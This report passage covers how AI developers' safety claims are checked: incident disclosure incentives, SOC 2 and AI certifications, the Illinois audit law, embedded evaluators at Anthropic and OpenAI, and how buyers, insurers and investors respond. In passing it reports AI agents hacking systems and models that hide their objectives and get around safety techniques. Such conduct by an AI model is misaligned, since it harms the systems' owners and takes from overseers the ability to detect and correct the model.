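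They can also lower D. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That removes one reason to stay silent, though the facts in the report might still help someone prove a case. Safe harbors also lower D, but the broadest ones weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

Protecting whistleblowers makes an undisclosed incident more likely to become known, because employees can report what the company would rather not disclose. Requiring outside testers to report what they find has the same effect. The Next Web reported that on 3 August Delangue called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Such a law would work only if companies expected to be caught breaking it, since outsiders had to find both the German wiki and the RubyGems incident.

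Uber's experience shows how serious the consequences of concealing an incident can be. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million of its riders and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 to keep quiet and did not disclose the breach for a year. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with US states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony.

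## What SOC 2 reports and other outside checks establish

Outsiders could check very little of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published about their incidents. Companies that store other businesses' data have faced the same distrust for decades, and in the United States they usually respond with a SOC 2 report.

### Inside a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign a report. The process is based on management's assertion, in which the company's managers describe their system and declare that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A control is any routine that reduces a risk, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day. The accountants test the controls and give their own opinion.

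The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria are general. For example, a company must allow access only to people it has authorised, but it can decide how to do this. The accountants then judge whether the controls it chose meet the criterion.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, so a company could pass the examination and then ignore its own procedures. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

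The vendor decides which products and which optional categories the accountants examine, and it can leave out the controls of its suppliers, such as the cloud company that hosts its servers. The report also lists "complementary user entity controls", the things each customer must do for the vendor's controls to work. These typically include removing former employees' access and protecting passwords.

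When a control did not work as described, the accountants record an exception. They can still give a clean, or "unqualified", opinion despite a few exceptions if the company met the criteria overall. Otherwise they qualify their opinion or, in the worst cases, give an adverse one. The AICPA restricts the full report to readers who know enough to interpret it. A company can also commission a SOC 3 report for the public, but this version leaves out the tests and their results.

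### Reading a page of findings

Larkfield, an invented vendor, sells a customer-service chatbot to hospitals. Its Type 2 report covers January to June, and the accountants gave a clean opinion. A hospital's security manager reads it in November and finds these four lines.

| Control | What the accountants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **IT staff close a leaver's accounts within one working day** | Checked 25 of 400 leavers | Two exceptions: closed after 9 and 31 days |
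| **Staff use two-step login to reach customer data** | Inspected the settings | No exceptions |
| **An outside firm tries to break into the network every year** | Obtained the firm's report | No exceptions |
| **A manager approves each new model version** | Checked records for 12 of 40 versions | No exceptions |

The two late closures are 8 percent of the sample, so if the sample is typical, about 32 of the 400 leavers kept their access too long. The hospital should ask what those two people could reach and whether they logged in after they left.

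The "no exceptions" beside the break-in test means only that the test took place. The testers might still have found serious security flaws, so the hospital should ask for a summary of their findings and proof that Larkfield fixed any flaws.

The accountants found a signature for every model version they checked, but they did not assess what the manager had looked at before signing. A version that gives patients dangerous advice could pass this control. The accountants also checked only 12 of the 40 approvals. If managers had skipped two, a random sample of that size would miss both about 48 percent of the time.

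Other limits appear elsewhere in the report. The accountants examined Larkfield's business service, not its consumer app, and left out the company that hosts both. Their testing ended in June. Larkfield may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since then, but its managers write that letter and no accountant checks it. Security also depends on the hospital. If the hospital never removes a former nurse's account, she can still log in, and patient data can leak even if the report is accurate.

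### Do attested companies have fewer breaches?

There seems to be no good public evidence on whether SOC 2 reports reduce breaches. The reports are confidential, so researchers can't easily tell which companies had clean ones, when, or for which products. A simple comparison of breach rates could also mislead in either direction. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek a report, which would make SOC 2 look effective even if it changed nothing. But companies that seek one also tend to hold a lot of valuable data, which attracts attackers, and may be better at noticing breaches, both of which could make SOC 2 look less effective than it is.

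The most encouraging figure comes from a different scheme. Cyber Essentials, which the British government backs, certifies five basic technical protections, including prompt software updates and malware defences. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer cyber-insurance claims. That is a large difference, but it compares organisations that chose to join with those that did not, so the scheme may deserve only part of the credit. Cyber Essentials also prescribes specific protections, while SOC 2 lets each company design its own. (Website trust seals, which are cheaper to earn than either, have a worse record.)

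The retailer Target passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, and two months later hackers began stealing about 40 million card numbers from its systems. The case shows that a buyer can infer little from a recent pass, though assessments may still be useful, since nobody knows how many thefts they prevented.

### An auditor paid by the audited

The company being examined chooses and pays the accounting firm. A firm that finds too many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

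The best evidence on outside checks comes from factory pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. Independent checks put the true figure at 59 percent.

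For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Smoke is easier to measure than computer security, which probably makes a lenient SOC 2 auditor harder to catch.

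Financial auditing has produced similar failures under closer supervision. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from practising before it, over accusations that the firm faked compliance with auditing standards in work that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The federal board that inspects auditors of public companies does not inspect SOC 2 work. Accounting firms instead review one another's practices, normally every three years.

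In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked for a former customer made comparable accusations about Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. The writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence, drafted the auditors' conclusions and relied on firms that rubber-stamped them. Delve denied the accusations, saying it supplied automation and templates while independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports. TechCrunch reported both sides but did not confirm that the allegations were true. Still, several companies sell software that collects the evidence and also introduce customers to auditors, and customers often choose on speed and price. A careful buyer should therefore look up the firm that signed a SOC 2 report before relying on it.

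### Two certificates for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI systems. To earn a certificate, a company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls and keep reviewing them. Auditors from a certification body check that it does so, then return each year until the certificate expires after three years. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum resistance to attack. A vendor could in principle document that its chatbot often fails in long conversations, explain why it accepts the risk, and keep its certificate.

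AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, examines the product more directly. It covers AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, and combines a review of the vendor's controls with technical tests of the agent at least every three months. A buyer learns something about how the agent behaved when testers attacked it. How much this tells the buyer depends on which attacks the testers tried and how closely the tested setup matches the buyer's own.

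The vendor pays for both certificates, so both have the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it a reason to care whether the agents it certifies fail, but it also has a reason to certify more of them.

### Illinois's audit, and whether a standard exists

Illinois's annual audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other and that payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

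These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can hire a different one the next year. Illinois did not adopt the remedies from Gujarat, which were random assignment of auditors and payment from a central fund.

According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The standard is largely the developer's own safety framework. In Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the law, points out that a developer could promise to do "A, B, C, and D", do all four, pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

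An audit of this kind can make the more careful company look worse. If one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both, the auditor must report a deviation only at the first, although it did far more testing. To correct for this, someone would have to judge how many tests are enough, which the Illinois law doesn't ask the auditor to do. A SOC 2 accountant at least compares the company's controls with criteria that the company did not write.

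TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement. Its representative Ninia Linero told legislators that without national standards or certifications, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that other trade groups called the requirement premature. New York had passed a similar requirement and then dropped it after months of negotiation.

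The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will itself encourage people to develop methods and expertise. It adds that an auditor only has to compare a company's conduct with its published promises, which does not require a settled theory of what makes a model safe.

The second reply works well for a promise such as "we will run this test before every release", but less well for the loose language in many frameworks. The centre concedes that nobody can meaningfully audit a statement like "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whether OpenAI or the Midas Project was reading the framework correctly. TechNet is right that such decisions are subjective, but without an auditor, the developer makes them alone. The centre suggests that Illinois officials publish non-binding guidance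 on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set standards for the frameworks themselves.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders see much more than the Illinois law will require. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped review the Hugging Face hack, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the private material and share their reasoned conclusions. The update compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks.

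METR decides what to publish. Under the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

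Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI safety institute. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges, however, that companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units used to meter a model's use.

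METR has used its freedom to disagree. In May, before the new arrangement, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported a conclusion about the danger from models that automate AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject in Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Karnofsky had described the pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lack dangerous capabilities, and in this case an outsider with access to private data publicly questioned such a finding.

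The redactions are a more serious limit than the October terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

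A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A small business that signs a confidentiality agreement can read the tests behind a SOC 2 opinion, but these legislators could not read the evidence behind METR's opinion, so they have to rely on METR's judgement and honesty.

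*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably fail the independence test that applies to an accountant, has too few people for the job, and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Its published criticisms are evidence against the idea that it simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. They don't answer the objection about power, because Anthropic can send METR away, which a bank can't do to its examiners. METR itself used to be careful about being compared to an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied that it had meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

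### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

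Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased, and read the models' raw reasoning. They may request more access and will publicly report what OpenAI granted or refused. OpenAI pays them nothing beyond computing and equipment.

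Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is important because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an unreleased research model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

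Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it, such as a claim that managers cancelled a safety test, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

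Of the other two, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside a model, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment. He welcomes the whole programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

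OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. This delay may be sensible when a report describes a weakness attackers could use, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response.

| Check | Independence | Access | What it judges | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
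| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Company pays the certification body | Management records and staff | How the organisation manages AI | Company shows the certificate |
| **AIUC-1** | Company pays for the audit and tests | Controls, and the agent itself | Controls, and behaviour under test | Company shows the certificate |
| **Illinois audit (from 2028)** | Developer pays, but not according to the result; no financial interests | Compliance records and internal controls | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Developer must publish a redacted copy |
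| **METR at Anthropic** | Unpaid; Anthropic can end the arrangement | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| **OpenAI's assessors** | Transluce is unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff | Selected models and records | Agreed questions about alignment and monitoring | Assessors, subject to redactions and, for Transluce, no results on internal-only models |

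Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. None of the published terms requires Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a release because an evaluator objects. The Illinois audit doesn't let the auditor delay a release either, but a developer can't cancel the audit after a bad report.

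## Whether customers, insurers and investors respond

Unlike an AI vendor's outside evaluators, customers, insurers and investors can withhold money. If they paid more for well-tested products and distrusted vendors that published nothing, vendors would have a commercial reason to test and publish, even if no court or regulator read the results. Economists worked out the conditions for this incentive more than forty years ago, and AI vendors' safety disclosures meet few of them.

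### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that sellers who know the quality of their products will usually reveal it voluntarily. Hotz and Xiao, who question this result, explain that it makes the usual worry about uninformed consumers look misplaced. The argument depends mainly on buyers being able to verify what a seller publishes, and on their noticing when a seller publishes nothing and asking why.

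Suppose four vendors, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, sell chatbots to hospitals, and each has privately tested how well its chatbot resists attacks. A hospital that knew the results would pay $90,000 a year for Ash's chatbot, $70,000 for Birch's, $50,000 for Cedar's and $30,000 for Dogwood's. If nobody publishes, the hospital can't tell them apart and offers each vendor the average, $60,000. Ash and Birch would both earn more by publishing, so they do. The hospital now knows that a silent vendor must be Cedar or Dogwood and offers $40,000, so Cedar publishes too. Economists call this process unraveling, and it leaves Dogwood with $30,000 whether it publishes or not, because the hospital can infer its result.

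It is easy to stop. The table starts with the same four vendors, all silent, and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Who publishes | What a silent vendor gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Ash, Birch, Cedar | $30,000 |
| **Publishing costs $15,000** | Ash, Birch | $40,000 |
| **Seven in ten hospitals assume a silent vendor is average** | Ash, Birch | $54,000 on average |
| **Four more vendors, equally good on average, never ran the test** | Ash, Birch | About $53,000 |
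| **Nobody can check a claim** | All four, each claiming Ash's result | Nobody is silent; each gets $60,000 |

If publishing costs $15,000, Cedar would net $35,000 by publishing and $40,000 by staying quiet, so it stays quiet. Inattentive buyers help weak vendors more. Dogwood earns $54,000 for a product worth $30,000 because most hospitals never ask why it has published nothing.

Some vendors never run the test, so a hospital that sees no result can't tell whether the vendor is hiding a bad one. A vendor that expects a bad result can also skip the test, which is easy for AI vendors because they mostly choose their own tests.

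If nobody can check safety claims, Dogwood copies Ash's, and the hospital learns to ignore all such documents. Ash then gets $30,000 a year less than its product is worth. If Ash spends $20,000 a year more than Dogwood on safety, it no longer has a commercial reason to keep doing so, and disclosure has become advertising. Deception law deters vendors from inventing test results, but does much less to deter them from publishing real results from easy tests.

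Products also differ in more than one way. A vendor with thirty test results can publish the ten best, and a buyer may not know that the other twenty exist. Hotz and Xiao add that even a good seller may prefer not to disclose, because buyers who can compare products closely may push prices down. They conclude that voluntary and mandatory disclosure can lead to different outcomes.

Salad dressing sold in American supermarkets provided a fair test of the theory. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s, manufacturers could add one cheaply and credibly. Alan Mathios (2000) used scanner data from New York stores and found that every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. Unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, so shoppers could not infer much from a missing label. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the law required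 labels, so shoppers did care about fat but had not treated a missing label as a warning.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found the same weakness in a laboratory game, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players revealed favourable information but tended to withhold worse information. Many of the players on the receiving end were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. A hospital that buys a chatbot every few years gets very little such feedback.

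### Seals and labels

A certifier can in principle check what buyers can't. One of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), is whether certifiers report accurately, and the website trust seal is a discouraging example.

TRUSTe ran the best-known privacy seal of the early web. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

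In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman argues that the sites with the most to gain from looking honest were the ones that sought TRUSTe's seal, and that TRUSTe did not check them thoroughly enough to keep them out. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show this pattern.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. That may well be true, but the seal concerned a site's privacy practices, and a site can describe those correctly and still send spam. The seal didn't help a visitor choose, though it was hardly evidence of fraud, since about 95 percent of the sealed sites were fine. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

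Apple's privacy labels are a better test of whether consumers respond, because researchers could count downloads. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a standard label on what data their app collects, much as AI developers write their own system cards.

Many labels are wrong. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), examined 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Among the apps whose labels said they collected no data, about 80 percent contained at least one tracking library, which is code that typically sends information about users to another company. About 69 percent contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. Apple allows some exceptions, so some of these labels may have complied with its rules.

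Apple's privacy labels seem to have affected sales anyway. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (2021), Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such label. After the label appeared, the average iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by 14 percent relative to its Android version, and its revenue by 15 percent. The drop was larger for apps that collected more data and for those with close substitutes. Apple was also tightening its tracking rules in the same period, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

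Together, the two studies are worrying. If people avoid apps that admit to collecting data, and nobody reliably catches the apps that falsely deny it, the label rewards developers who lie. Users may also misread the label. When Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), many misunderstood its terms.

People will sometimes pay for better protection if they see information about it when they buy. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Janice Tsai and colleagues had participants buy real goods using a shopping search engine that displayed each store's privacy rating. Participants paid roughly 60 cents more on a $15 purchase (about 4 percent) to use a store with a better rating. That rating appeared beside the price and took a second to read, whereas an AI system card can run to hundreds of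 pages, and few people see one before they open a chatbot.

The evidence on AI itself is mostly about attitudes. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A label saying that auditors had approved an AI system significantly increased people's trust and their stated willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But participants were reacting to imagined situations, and the label raised their trust without their knowing how good the audit was, so a lenient certifier could benefit from the same effect. No field study appears to have tested whether a system card, a red-teaming summary or a safety certificate changes which AI product people use.

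### What business buyers say and what they buy

Companies have more reason than consumers to read the documents, and they have staff whose job is to do so. They often require a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate before they will consider a vendor, but then choose among the qualifying vendors on other grounds. A hospital might receive five bids for a chatbot, drop two because the vendors have no SOC 2 report, and choose the cheapest remaining one that performs well enough.

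A vendor therefore gains a great deal from meeting buyers' disclosure requirements and almost nothing from doing so better than its rivals, so it has reason to meet them as cheaply as buyers will accept. This partly explains the demand for fast, easy audits. The requirements can still do some good, since a start-up with no security routines may adopt some to meet them. But if buyers ask only whether a system card exists, a vendor gains no advantage with them by making it detailed and candid.

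Buyers say safety matters to them. In a 2024 survey of 600 American technology decision-makers by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 46 percent cited security and safety as a reason for switching AI models, 44 percent cited price and 42 percent cited performance. These figures are too close to support a firm ranking. The survey also grouped security with safety, and a buyer worried about leaks of company data may not care about tests for dangerous capabilities. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety.

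But in a smaller Menlo survey in mid-2025, only 11 percent of respondents had actually changed vendors in the past year. Two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from their existing vendor, and Menlo concluded that performance drove the choice. Buyers who switch this rarely can't quickly punish a vendor for a bad safety record.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed hacks by their models in July 2026, which provided a rough natural test of how customers respond. OpenAI's hack was much worse, so Anthropic might have expected to gain customers. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45 percent higher than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a slowdown and thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributes this to the practical quality of the models, data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model and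 perhaps the season. Business customers showed no sign that quarter of leaving OpenAI in large numbers over the hack, but a single quarter in which both companies also released new products can't isolate the effect of a disclosure.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI vendors with better published safety results win more contracts. Researchers could test this by taking a large set of tenders, recording what each bidder had published, and checking whether bidders with better safety results won more often, after allowing for price and performance.

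### The government as a customer

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies, told them to obtain at least four things when they buy a large language model: the vendor's acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. A vendor that wants federal business therefore has a commercial reason to produce a card, even where no state law requires one.

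The rule came from a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI, and it mainly concerns whether models give truthful and neutral answers. It set no minimum score on any safety test. A large vendor could mostly comply with documents it had already published, so the rule probably changes more for small vendors. It also makes the card another requirement vendors must meet to sell their products.

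In 2026 the federal government, as a customer, penalised Anthropic for a safety limit. In February President Trump said he had directed all agencies to stop using the company's technology because it would not allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose. The uses it refused included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

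This dispute was over what a customer could do with a model, not over a published test, but it shows that a buyer can pay close attention to a vendor's safety rules and prefer a vendor without them. The unraveling argument depends on all buyers agreeing about what counts as better, and here they did not.

### Insurers

Insurers ought to read safety disclosures more closely than anyone else, since they lose money when a product they have misjudged goes wrong. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that insurers can also correct weak incentives to take care. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours are safer too, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. On this argument, an insurer that covers many companies using the same AI model would have good reason to demand that the vendor make it safer.

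A hypothetical example shows what a test result could be worth. A clinic's chatbot has 200,000 long conversations a year, and its safeguards fail in 3 percent of them, or 6,000. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a $5 million claim, the expected cost is $3 million a year. With a model that fails in 1 percent, the expected cost would be $1 million. An insurer that trusted both failure rates could charge the clinic $2 million less for using the safer model, giving the clinic a strong reason to choose it.

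Most insurers are taking a much cruder approach, seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. One filing, by W.R. Berkley, would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI claims. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

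An exclusion that broad applies equally to a company using the most thoroughly tested model and one using the worst. The vendor's system card cannot lower the customer's premium for AI risk, because the policy does not cover that risk.

CSIS traces the retreat largely to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the controls customers describe exist. A vendor's card would provide only a small part of this information, since much of the risk depends on how the customer has set up the system. Insurers also lack a record of typical losses. Claims and losses linked to false AI output have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. In the clinic example, the insurer would know the 3 percent but have to guess the $5 million.

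Published results may be getting less useful to insurers. According to a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, vendors restrict access to some of the most advanced models, and many models now score near the maximum on public benchmarks. Insurers therefore can't tell the models apart and must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

A few specialist insurers do use test results. The clearest example is Munich Re's aiSure policy, on sale since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re loses money if a performance claim is wrong, so it has a strong reason to check the claim first. It ran its own evaluation of one product it covers, a mortgage-screening tool. The most informative tests in this market are therefore run by insurers rather than published by vendors.

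Other insurers, such as Beazley, require answers about AI governance before they offer cover, according to CSIS. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. These sums are small compared with the claims that large vendors face. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, which would leave no outside underwriter to question their AI governance.

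In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 percent said they wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Most of them can't yet buy such cover, so the survey doesn't show whether they would actually pay.

Opinions differ on whether insurers will become good judges of safety once they have more data. Semafor sees a hopeful precedent in cyber insurance, where early losses led insurers to raise premiums, narrow their cover and develop better models of risk. CSIS is warier, citing work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions, and did little to make customers more secure. CSIS proposes licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems against common standards and collecting incident reports in a national database.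 Both measures would supply the verified claims that the theory of voluntary disclosure requires.

### Investors

The most encouraging evidence about investors comes from cybersecurity. In *Market Value of Voluntary Disclosures Concerning Information Security* (2010), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Tashfeen Sohail studied American companies' annual reports from 2000 to 2004, when discussing information security was voluntary. They compared 1,641 reports that discussed it with 19,266 that did not. Companies that discussed their security had higher market values than otherwise comparable companies, and the link was strongest for those that described how they were protecting themselves.

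The study can't establish that disclosure raised the share price. Well-managed companies may be more valuable and more willing to write about security, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. Only about 8 percent of the reports mentioned security, so the companies that mentioned it stood out. Investors would learn much less from a discussion of security today, because the SEC now requires one in every annual report.

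Anthropic's share offering was the first chance to see how public investors respond to a frontier developer whose reputation rests on safety. Beforehand, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check the filing for safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and to ask whether stronger safeguards might slow the company's releases. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October 2026 and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), amended it on 2 November.

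*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan quotes the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

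Anthropic states in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover. Its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company has also given some indemnities with no upper limit, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic warns investors that delaying or restricting a model for further safety testing could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

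The length of these warnings is weak evidence of candour. Securities law requires a company selling shares to describe its material risks, and investors who lose money can sue over an omission, so lawyers include everything they can think of. The filing is also written for a narrow audience, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible.

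Investors were not put off. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. These results show neither approval of the company's candour nor indifference to it. Investors had read the warnings before the company set the price, so any effect was already in the price, and American offerings have on average risen by nearly a fifth on their first day since 1980. Prediction markets did react to a specific piece of news, marking down the company's value by about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue became known, according to Mowshowitz.

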